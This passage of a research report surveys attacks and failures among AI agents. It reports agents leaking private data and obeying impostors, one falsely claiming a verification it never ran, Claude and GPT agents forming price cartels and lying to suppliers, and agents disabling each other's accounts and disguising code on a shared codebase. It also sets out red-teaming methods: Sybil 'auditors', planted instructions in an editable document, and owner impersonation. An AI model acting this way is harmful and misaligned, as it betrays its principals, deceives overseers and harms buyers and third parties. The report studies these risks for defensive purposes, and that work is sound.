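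Microsoft Research counts two victims in this case. The second is the proxy's principal, who didn't know their agent was working for a stranger. Microsoft Research saw the same pattern elsewhere on the platform. Some agents gave the attacker summaries of other agents' private messages. Others forwarded fake security alerts to their own principals, so the attacker reached people it had never contacted directly.

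### A false accusation and three false auditors

The other two attacks exploited agents' tendency to rely on each other's opinions. In one, the attacker got an agent to falsely claim on the forum that a third agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then prompted a few more agents to comment on the post and vote for it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that had posted the accusation.

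Some agents made up supporting evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent objected that the thread was a witch hunt and got more downvotes than upvotes. Because agents with low scores could lose their tools, the platform's own protection may have discouraged dissent. The attacker posted nothing under its own name, so the accusation put the posting agent's reputation at risk instead of the attacker's, although that agent's principal had neither written nor approved the post.

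In the last attack, the researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names, using only the standard sign-up. From these accounts, they sent the same agent differently worded messages about an audit that didn't exist. Each message named the other two accounts as independent auditors who could confirm the story, so an agent that checked with them would get its confirmation from the same attacker.

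Microsoft Research reports that "many" agents complied. One received the three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and number of messages. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, which is worse than a leak because the text could influence everything the agent did afterwards. A third claimed it had already completed the verification, but the system logs had no record of it.

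### Agents that resisted

Some agents refused the false auditors, including one that wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". A few others had become cautious before anyone attacked them. One regularly warned the forum about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data.

Another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had previously worked. According to Microsoft Research, the manifesto summed up a discussion that the attacks had started, and some new agents picked up its norms before they had faced any attack.

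This is encouraging but hard to interpret. The researchers don't report how often the same attack succeeded before and after the manifesto, or whether agents that hadn't read it also became more cautious. An agent could also repeat the manifesto's phrases when refusing something it would have refused anyway.

The good norms also seem to have spread much as the false accusation did, through a popular post that other agents read and repeated. An attacker could write a popular manifesto too, arguing that agents should always cooperate with audits. Agents would then be more likely to cooperate with the three false auditors.

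### What these case studies leave open

Microsoft Research presents the attacks as case studies, without success rates or control groups. The case studies are good evidence that such attacks can happen on a working platform with some protections in place, but poor evidence of how often they happen.

If each agent independently had a 61% chance of obeying the message, all six agents in a chain would obey about one time in twenty. Researchers who tried several versions and published the one that worked could easily get the study's most impressive result, six agents out of six. The study doesn't report how many attempts failed or break down the results by model. GPT-4o was much easier to manipulate than GPT-4.1 in Microsoft's earlier market simulation, so it may account for many of the cases in which agents obeyed.

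The study also lacks comparison runs of the kind described earlier, so it doesn't show what the go-betweens contributed. For the medical details, the researchers could have had the attacker ask the target the proxy's questions directly. If the target had answered just as fully, the proxy would have hidden the attacker but not made the leak more likely. For the accusation, they could have posted a harmless claim with the same early votes, because agents that wake up every few minutes and look for something to do might write hundreds of comments about anything popular.

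Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of these patterns. The chain of messages does need several agents, but it is easy to test whether a single agent will tell a polite stranger about its principal's health.

The platform was also internal, so the principals were presumably colleagues. Agents in one company have more reason to help each other than agents of rival firms do, so they might be more guarded elsewhere. Microsoft Research calls for controlled benchmarks to measure these risks.

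### Agents that obeyed people who were not their owners

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in different models. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Four of the six main agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, its own virtual machine and access to the chat service Discord, where other people could talk to it. Most of the attackers were humans rather than agents.

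The agents did most of what strangers asked unless it looked obviously harmful. One researcher blamed an agent for a privacy breach, said time was running out, and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent gave him 124 records, and later the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another researcher asked an agent for the Social Security number contained in an email, and the agent refused. When he asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number included.

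A researcher tried to impersonate an agent's owner by taking the owner's display name. In an existing channel, the attempt failed because the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was different. In a new private channel, the same agent accepted the name without checking, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

Some of these attacks used the agent against third parties. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The document was on a site where the researcher could edit it, and he later added instructions disguised as holidays with special customs. The agent refused about half the time at first, but complied in every case after he reworded the instructions. It removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It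 also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to control that agent too.

After the two weeks, another researcher posed as the owner and told the same agent an invented story about an emergency, which included defamatory claims about a named person. The agent emailed the story to its contacts, and within minutes several recipients wrote to ask about it. As in the forum accusation, the recipients saw a warning from an agent they knew.

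Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents lack a stakeholder model, a reliable representation of whom they serve, who else is involved, and what they owe to each. The agents tend to satisfy whoever has spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. This explanation fits the successful attacks but doesn't account for the refusals.

Agents refused quite a few attacks. For example, one researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a message telling other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. He encoded the instructions, put them in an image and disguised them as a system update, and the agent refused each time. This attack is similar to the chain message that all six of Microsoft's agents passed on, but the two cases involved different models and different disguises. Safety training probably covers familiar tricks like encoded commands and fake updates, while Microsoft's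 message was a game in plain language.

Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to give strangers direct access to an agent's communication channels. Their results therefore don't show how a carefully configured personal assistant would behave. But an agent that negotiates with other people's agents can't follow that advice.

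One of the refusals relied on a flawed check. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, and an impostor in control of that account would also have said that everything was fine. The two agents then congratulated each other on reaching the same conclusion, although the second agent's agreement added almost no evidence because both had relied on the same source.

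### Why counting witnesses fails

The value of several witnesses depends on their independence. The formula for the garage's brake report can be extended to show this. Let p be the initial probability that an audit is real, and q the probability that a witness would confirm a fake one. If n independent witnesses confirm the audit, the probability that it is real becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)qⁿ).

With q = 20%, one witness raises the probability from 10% to 36%, and three raise it to 93%. But if one person runs all three accounts, the second and third confirmations are certain to follow the first, and the probability stays at 36%. An agent that counts each account as a separate witness will be 93% confident based on one stranger's word.

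*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies how a group can reach decisions when some members are unreliable. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander and some of the lieutenants may be traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". The loyal lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent different orders or the other lieutenant is lying. Lamport and colleagues extend this argument to larger groups and show that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so fewer than one third of the group can be traitors.

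In an example that Yang and colleagues apply to language-model agents, a group of seven can tolerate two faulty members but not three. With three faulty members, the group may well decide correctly, since the other four are honest, but a correct decision is no longer guaranteed.

If the generals in the Byzantine generals problem sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, a lieutenant can't misreport what the commander said, and the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. But this requires the lieutenants to pass on the original signed order. If an agent summarises a message instead, the sender's signature doesn't cover the summary, so the recipient again has to trust the agent.

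The one-third limit also assumes that the size of the group is fixed and that each general is a different person. On a platform with free registration, an attacker can add false accounts, and adding 50 to a group of 100 honest agents gives the attacker a third of the total. Opening 50 accounts isn't much harder than opening three, unless the platform charges for them or checks who is behind them.

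The attack needed only three false auditors, far fewer than 50 accounts, because the attacker told the victim whom to ask. The hundred or so other agents on the platform made no difference because the victim didn't consult them. An agent that chose at random whom to consult would be much harder to fool this way.

Limiting everyone to one account would have stopped the false auditors but not the false accusation, because most of the 42 agents in that thread presumably belonged to real and separate principals. Many were repeating or embellishing a post they had just read, so they weren't independent witnesses. The platform's logs, unlike more comments, could probably have settled whether the accused agent had been probing for permissions.

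## Collusion and sabotage without an outside attacker

Agents can harm people even when nobody has planned an attack and every agent faithfully serves its own principal. Two sellers' agents that each try to earn as much as possible may both settle on a high price, which the buyer has to pay. Agents with incompatible tasks may treat each other as obstacles, and one may destroy work that another's principal wanted. Hammond and colleagues call these failures collusion and conflict, respectively.

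### A high price without a conversation

Suppose two shops sell the same refurbished laptop, which costs each of them $600. Ten buyers a day want one, and each would pay up to $900. The shops' agents post prices on a public board every morning, and the buyers' agents choose the cheaper shop or split evenly if the prices are equal. If one shop charges $700, the other can win all ten buyers by charging $690, and the undercutting can continue until the price is close to cost. If it stops with both shops at $610, each sells five laptops and makes $50 a day.

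The first shop's agent raises its price to $880, and the second agent sees this on the board the next day. If the second agent stays at $610, it will sell ten laptops and make $100. If it also charges $880, it will sell five and make $1,400. It could make more that day by charging $870, which would bring in all ten buyers and $2,700. But the first agent would probably respond by going back to $610, and both shops would again make $50 a day. Over two days, the second shop would make $2,750 by undercutting and $2,800 by matching. Each agent can work this out without communicating with the other.

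More sellers make this only slightly harder. If n sellers share the profit equally, one that slightly undercuts the others gets about n times its usual share for one round and then almost nothing. As long as nobody knows which round will be the last, matching the others' price is worthwhile if the sellers expect at least n more rounds, counting the current one. Eight shops that change their prices daily would need to expect only eight more days of business, counting the current day.

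Each buyer now pays $270 more than during the price war. But the buyer's agent has received only two price quotes, both accurate, and neither contains an instruction or a question about the buyer's budget. A filter on its incoming messages couldn't block these quotes without also blocking honest ones. Identical prices aren't suspicious, because competing shops with the same costs also end up at the same price. To notice the problem, the agent would need to know what the laptops cost the shops or how the prices had moved. If the shops' agents did discuss prices, they would do it in a channel that the buyer's agent never reads.

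### Anthropic's pricing experiment

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar market. The researchers put between three and eight Claude agents in a Bertrand game, the standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

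The researchers then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but gives no prices for this version of the game. Since competition can also produce identical prices, it is hard to tell how much buyers would have lost. The version with the private channel is stronger evidence of collusion, because the agents put their agreement in writing.

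It is also unclear whether agents from different developers would do the same. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices even when they have many options. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a code branch the same name. Two copies might therefore arrive at the same high price, while a competitor's model might choose a different one. But an agent can copy a rival's price from a public board even if their models tend to make different choices.

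Similarity doesn't always help the agents cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. The agents could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at once, which greatly reduced their rewards.

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, because they will have different contexts and "presumably, won't all be Claudes". But results from copies of one model may still apply to some markets, since competing shops could easily rent the same model.

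### Cartels between different companies' models

Vending-Bench Arena provides some evidence about agents from different developers. It is a competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, a test by the startup Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists inventory, pricing and negotiations with suppliers, some of them adversarial, among the agent's tasks. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, and Futurism reports that this leads to price wars. The agents can email each other, trade and transfer money. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models, because the rivals had human pseudonyms.

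In an earlier Arena against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 told a rival it was already coordinating with the agent running GPT-5.2. It also lied to a supplier, claiming to have much lower quotes from other distributors. The lie is an ordinary attack on a counterpart, like the false rival offer for the laptop. The cartel instead harms the customers, who take no part in the emails.

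In the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed the cartel, suggesting that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

If customers always bought the cheapest drink, cutting the price by a cent would have nearly tripled Sol's profit, because Sol would have made all of the sales at 64 cents' profit per bottle instead of a third of them at 65 cents. But customers would have saved only a cent per bottle. A cartel can therefore fall apart without helping buyers much, unless the other sellers respond by starting a price war.

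These results show that agents from different developers can agree to fix prices, at least in a simulation. The agents wrote to each other, so the results don't show that such agents would match prices without communicating. Models also differ in how readily they collude. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, only Claude Fable 5 initiated price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

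### The training that Anthropic blamed

Anthropic partly explained this behaviour in the safety document it published with Claude Opus 4.8, which is quoted in the review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*. Anthropic had trained the earlier Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It left this training out of Opus 4.8.

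Anderson writes that the lying, cartels and threats then disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports finding no deception or power-seeking, but Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models. Deception and collusion may therefore have partly different causes. An agent can propose a minimum price without saying anything false.

Removing the training also had drawbacks. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.8 made less money because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. The review suggests that the same change may have made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection. In one comparison, the attack rate was 0.26% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Opus 4.7. The two models presumably differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that removing the training was responsible.

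Training agents to cooperate also carries risks. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from an orchestrator made them more likely to defer to other agents in the Hugging Face attack. An agent that defers easily might also join a cartel if other sellers ask it to. Anderson argues that developers have to avoid collusion, conflict and failures to coordinate together, and that reducing one can make another worse.

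Anthropic has since said it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, but that this is still "unsettled science". By then, models had already gone back to forming cartels and lying. Andon Labs saw deceptive negotiation again in Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds while setting a record score.

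Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 nevertheless calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit. Both findings could be right, because much of such an audit concerns whether the model misleads its users or helps them do harm, and an agent that fixes prices to make its owner richer isn't misleading its owner.

The review of the Opus 4.8 card argues that models can easily tell that Vending-Bench is a test, and compares lying in it to lying in the board game Diplomacy, where players expect it. This is a good reason not to treat the number of cartels in the Arena as a forecast. But a real shop owner may also tell an agent to make as much money as possible, and an agent that sees business as a game could behave the same way.

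### Three agents and one codebase

Agents with conflicting tasks can do more direct damage. Anthropic set up an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model had to convert a program on a shared machine from Python, each to a different language. None initially knew about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, observing each run for four hours.

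Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs. Some disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

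Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. If three engineers had each assigned one of these tasks, each agent would have served its principal faithfully in a narrow sense, but two of the engineers would still have lost their work. The conflict is a more destructive version of Alice and Bob's over the login code. In one run, a Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out. It recognised that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against the prospect of an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

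Anthropic classifies the conflicts by whether they ended by force, with all but one agent giving up, or in a truce that every agent accepted. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. But more capable models weren't consistently more peaceful, since the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reaching a truce.

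A truce among three copies of the same model is weak evidence of how different models would treat each other. If each copy will compromise once another proposes it, all three will stop fighting. But if one of them met an agent that kept escalating, its willingness to compromise might make its principal lose. Running one Opus 4.6 agent with two Mythos 5 agents would test this better than more runs with three copies.

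Some of the truces also disadvantaged a principal. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. A human might have been happy with the result, but as with the cartel, the agents made a deal without consulting the people it disadvantaged, in this case the losing agents' users.

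The sabotage depended on agents having administrative control of a shared machine. Companies rarely give their competitors' agents that much access, so such sabotage seems more likely between teams in one organisation. But agents that share only a service can still interfere with each other, even if none of them is hostile. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

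### Trust in unreliable peers

The agents in the codebase were too quick to assume bad intentions, but agents can also be too trusting. To test this, Anthropic had a listening agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, except that one lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so the honest scouts would eventually contradict the liar. The researchers didn't warn the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

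Newer models generally did better. On the routing task, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. This skill wouldn't help the laptop buyer much, because it depends on an honest source contradicting the dishonest one, and both shops charge the same $880.

A second test required agents to trust a peer who disagreed with everyone else. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents had other facts that favoured the right one. Over 400 runs per model, about 85% of Mythos 5 groups chose correctly, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

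If a majority means at least three of the four votes, random voting would have picked the right option 31% of the time, so most models did about as well as chance or worse. Making agents more suspicious might help against the lying scout, but it would make them even less likely to believe the one colleague who knows something important. Anthropic therefore argues that trust should depend on the source and the situation, and that agents need something like the reputations and courts that help people decide whom to believe.

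### Security, safety or competition policy

The conflict over the codebase is in practice a security problem. Agents locked accounts and deployed malware, and an administrator who found this on a company's server would have to contain it whether or not anyone had intended it. Silent price matching is much less natural to treat as a security problem. A threat model must include an adversary that the defender could restrict, but the shops' agents only read public prices and set their own. Stopping them from doing either would also stop them from competing.

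There is a good argument for treating collusion and sabotage as safety problems, because developers can influence how readily their models collude or escalate, and buyers can't. The large differences between Claude models in the codebase experiment suggest that developers' efforts could make a real difference. But a developer can only change its own models, and a shop owner who wants high prices could rent another developer's. It may also be hard to train an agent to negotiate hard for its principal without making it more inclined to form cartels.

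Competition law already deals with the harm to the buyer. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, as ProMarket summarises it, prohibits anticompetitive "concerted action", which includes price fixing. If real companies' agents made an agreement like Sol's $2.15 minimum, it would be an obvious candidate for prosecution. It might be easier to prove than a cartel between people, because the agents' messages could be in the companies' logs. Researchers have studied whether agents could hide their messages from people monitoring them, which would make such evidence harder to find.

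Silent matching is harder to prosecute because US courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and a shop that independently follows a rival's public price hasn't necessarily made one. The buyer loses the same $270 with or without an agreement. Competition authorities still seem better placed than security teams to handle this, since they can investigate costs and price histories across a whole market, while the buyer's agent may see only two quotes for $880.

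## What existing security frameworks cover and leave out

A company about to send an agent to negotiate with strangers would probably start with a published list of risks. Security teams use these lists to decide what to test and which protections to buy, so they can easily overlook an attack that isn't listed. Many of the best-known lists come from OWASP, an open community of security specialists, which maintains one for applications built on language models and another for agents.

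### OWASP's list for language-model applications

OWASP (2026) released its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. Prompt injection is still first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than it needs). The other seven risks are misinformation, data or model poisoning, compromised suppliers, uncontrolled resource use, exposure of hidden context, flaws in the data stores a system searches, and careless handling of model output.

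The heading "sensitive information disclosure" fits the agent that gave away part of a customer's Social Security number, and a car seller's agent that states its minimum price. It fits less well when the other side works out a limit from three offers, because the agent never discloses the number. "Misinformation" is the closest heading for the seller's false claim about a rival customer, but the list covers risks to the application a team is building, and this claim comes from someone else's application.

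In its announcement, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who concludes that teams should "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Such containment would stop the injected order to pay $1,000 for a laptop, but not the $890 payment that followed the false claim, because the agent had the authority to make that payment.

### Forged messages and false messages

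OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025. Its seventh entry, ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", seems from its name to cover attacks between agents. OWASP illustrates it with spoofed messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as a problem of unauthenticated or unprotected messages.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues agent failures under the codes in OWASP's list and publishes its own rules for applying them. Its rule for ASI07 applies only when an "in-flight message between agents is injected, spoofed, replayed, intercepted, or altered". The false rival offer doesn't qualify, because it reaches the buyer's agent exactly as the seller's agent wrote it. A company could therefore authenticate and encrypt every message and consider ASI07 dealt with, but its agent would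 be just as easy to deceive.

OWASP's view may be broader than these summaries suggest. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, OWASP also recognises that an attacker could exploit words that two organisations' agents interpret differently. For example, one agent might take "deadline" to mean the day the goods leave the warehouse, and the other the day they arrive. An attacker could exploit this difference without tampering with any messages, but the attack depends on an ambiguous term, and a statement such as "another customer has offered $880" doesn't contain one.

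ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", is a better candidate for the lie. Under the registry's rule, it applies when "instructions or content" from an attacker redirect an agent's "objective, decisions, or action path". The seller's lie is content that changes the buyer's agent's decision, so on a literal reading ASI01 covers it. The name fits less well, because the agent's goal is still to buy the laptop as cheaply as possible. The rule also has the same weakness as the broadest definitions of prompt injection, because only the word "attacker" distinguishes the lie from an honest warning.

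OWASP's entry for deception, ASI09 "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", covers only the deception of people. It concerns operators who approve harmful actions because an agent has given them a confident and polished explanation. If a garage's agent persuades a car owner to spend $300 replacing good brake pads, ASI09 seems to apply. If the garage's agent instead persuades the owner's agent, which pays without asking the owner, ASI09 doesn't apply, even though the owner loses the same amount.

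### Identity, cascades and rogue agents

The entry on identity, ASI03, covers agents that, in TechRepublic's words, "reuse, escalate, or leak inherited credentials or access". That description fits the finance agent that used its own valid credential to pay a stranger's invoice. It doesn't really fit the courier's agent that asked about the buyer's budget on the seller's behalf, because nobody borrowed or leaked a credential. It also leaves out the three false auditors on Microsoft's platform, because each account was properly registered and the deception was that one party controlled all three.

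ASI08 covers cascading failures, in which "false signals" spread through automated systems with growing impact. The false accusation that drew 299 comments is a good example, but the false auditors are not, because they wrote directly to their victim and didn't rely on a signal spreading.

ASI10, "Rogue Agents", is the natural entry for the Claude agents that disabled each other's accounts while working on one codebase. The registry's rule covers agents that behave harmfully or deceptively "outside its intended function or authorized scope", including agents that an adversary operates. Whether a seller's agent that lies to a buyer is rogue depends on whose intentions count, because the seller may have intended the lie and the buyer would regard the seller as an adversary.

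Agents that form an explicit cartel could also count as rogue, since most companies presumably don't authorise their agents to fix prices. It is harder to call two shops' agents rogue if they match each other's price at $880 without communicating, since setting prices is their job.

### NIST and MITRE

NIST's vocabulary of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, such as compromising privacy. These goals are broad enough to include attacks that OWASP's entries miss. A buyer's limit is private information whether the seller's agent asks for it or infers it from offers. The false auditors also aimed to compromise privacy when they requested other agents' conversations. But a classification by goal doesn't capture that the auditors succeeded by posing as independent parties, so a security team can't use it to decide what to test.

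MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains another widely used reference, ATLAS. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes it as a catalogue of adversaries' tactics and techniques against systems that use AI, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK framework. This format suits attacks in which an identifiable attacker acts on a victim's system. It is awkward for silent price matching, where there may be no attacker and the buyer's agent works perfectly.

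### When no one governs all the agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, instead starts from who has authority over the agents. It distinguishes three situations:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept its rules.
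- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure, and no authority can impose common rules.

In one of its examples, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. If the seller's agent had belonged to the same company, the company could have cancelled the order. On a marketplace, its practical recourse is the dispute process. If the seller is a stranger on the open internet, there might be nobody to complain to.

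The same mistake therefore has different consequences, and different people can address it. To guard against deceptive bargaining, for example, a company can require a human to approve its agent's large purchases, but only the marketplace can set standards of conduct for both sides, arbitrate disputes and record who has cheated. In an open environment, even a record may be useless, because a dishonest agent can come back under another name.

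*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also points out that collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents collude. A seller has little reason to check whether its own agent has joined a cartel that makes it money, so the marketplace would have to require monitoring from everyone. A company worried about leaking its own secrets would monitor its agent without being required to.

One organisation can govern agents that serve different principals, and those principals can still harm each other. Microsoft's internal platform had one operator but many principals, and an attacker could get one principal's medical details through another principal's agent. A single authority does make it easier to investigate and clean up afterwards.

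A company can also put itself in the wrong tier. Suppose a shop designs its customer-service agent for human customers and controls every agent in the system. When a customer sends an agent instead, the shop is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern, even though its own software hasn't changed.

At the federated tier, the framework leaves out cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. It describes deceptive bargaining as a strategy that emerges while the agent is running, perhaps against its principal's wishes. It therefore does not cover a seller who joins a marketplace, accepts its ban on lying and then tells its agent to lie. The framework's advice for open environments does fit such a seller, because it is to assume that any counterpart may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first.

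### How the frameworks compare

| Attack | OWASP list for LLM applications | OWASP list for agents | NIST vocabulary | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading messages | Partly covered, as misinformation | Partly covered, on a broad reading of ASI01 | Partly covered, if a bad bargain violates integrity | Covered, as deceptive bargaining |
| Extracting or inferring private facts | Partly covered: disclosure, but not clearly inference | Partly covered, if an attacker's content causes the leak | Covered, as a privacy compromise | Partly covered: leaks, but not clearly inference |
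| Relays through third parties | Partly covered, if the relay carries an injected instruction | Partly covered, if an agent misuses a credential | Partly covered, as indirect prompt injection | Covered, as confused deputies and spreading infections |
| False witnesses | Absent | Partly covered, if a false signal cascades | Partly covered, by goal only | Covered, as Sybil attacks |
| Collusion | Absent | Partly covered: explicit cartels, but not silent matching | Absent | Covered, including silent matching |
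| Sabotage between agents | Partly covered, as excessive agency | Covered, as rogue agents | Partly covered, as loss of availability | Partly covered |

The last column looks best partly because the Gradient Institute set out to study interactions between agents, while the OWASP lists also have to cover leaked passwords and faulty plug-ins. The Institute's work has weaknesses too. On sabotage, it discusses agents that exhaust a shared resource, such as a daily allowance of calls to a paid service, which is different from agents deliberately shutting each other down.

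It introduces Sybil attacks only for open environments, although Microsoft's researchers created their three auditors on an internal platform. Open platforms probably make such attacks easier. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers identified only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. That is about 88 agents per person, but one person can openly run many agents, so the ratio doesn't show how many agents posed as independent parties.

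### An audit of sixteen frameworks

In a March 2026 study written in response to a NIST request for information, Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure coverage more systematically. They compiled an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems, then had generative AI use it to propose threats that single models don't face. This produced about 1,700 candidates. After a review by an expert with a professional certification from Nvidia, they organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories. Three of these also appear in other lists: injection, memory poisoning and data leakage. The other six cover tool use, exploitation of trust between agents, verification of identities and origins, workflow design, problems of timing and monitoring, and unpredictable agent behaviour (non-determinism).

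Sixteen frameworks were scored against every item on a three-point scale, with an average of 2 as the minimum expected. Non-determinism had the lowest average across all the frameworks, at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. No framework covered five of the threats. OWASP's work on agents had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department ranked first for development and operation.

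OWASP's 65.3% is hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that no framework covers a majority of any category. The scoring scale may explain the discrepancy. If scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3, then 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, just below the expected minimum. On that scale, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. If a score of 1 counted as 0% instead, OWASP would get about 48%. This is a guess about the method, but it is a reason not to conclude from the 65.3% that OWASP covers two thirds of the threats.

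The audit's nine categories also don't distinguish agents by whom they serve, and many of the threats arise within one organisation. In one threat, a person approves what looks like a simple request from one agent without seeing that a second agent will then make a payment and a third will change a financial database. In another, a malicious browser extension hijacks the keyboard shortcuts that people use to approve actions, which hardly requires several agents. A framework could therefore score well by covering such threats, even if it doesn't address dishonest agents that serve other principals.

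### A grid with empty cells

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* looks for gaps in research rather than in frameworks. It sorts 116 papers into a grid whose seven rows are the parts of an agent system: the underlying model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem, and governance. Three of the four columns are for attacks that take effect within one call to the model, within one session, and across sessions. The fourth is for attacks that sit in the model's weights or have no distinct payload. Many papers belong in only one of the 28 cells, but some belong in several, for a total of 144 assignments.

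Seven cells contain no published defence, although the survey found documented attacks in three of them. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests either of the last two columns. Coordination, ecosystem and governance together account for nine of the 144 assignments in those columns, or 6.3%.

The seven empty cells are less striking than they sound, because only 18 of the papers are about defences. If each covered 1.24 cells, the average for the whole collection, they would fill at most 22 of the 28 cells, leaving at least six empty however researchers chose their topics. A single author also sorted all the papers, with no second person to check, and claims to be accurate only to within one paper per cell. The lack of benchmarks for slow attacks is a more useful finding, because progress against those attacks is hard to measure without benchmarks.

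The grid has no dimension for ownership either, so its coordination row can hold both a company's own helper agents and a rival's negotiator. The across-sessions column may also miss some cross-principal attacks, because it requires an attack to write something to memory that persists between sessions. For example, a seller could negotiate with the same buyer 25 times to average out the noise in the buyer's offers. The seller remembers the offers but leaves nothing in the buyer's memory, so the attack might not count as across-sessions.

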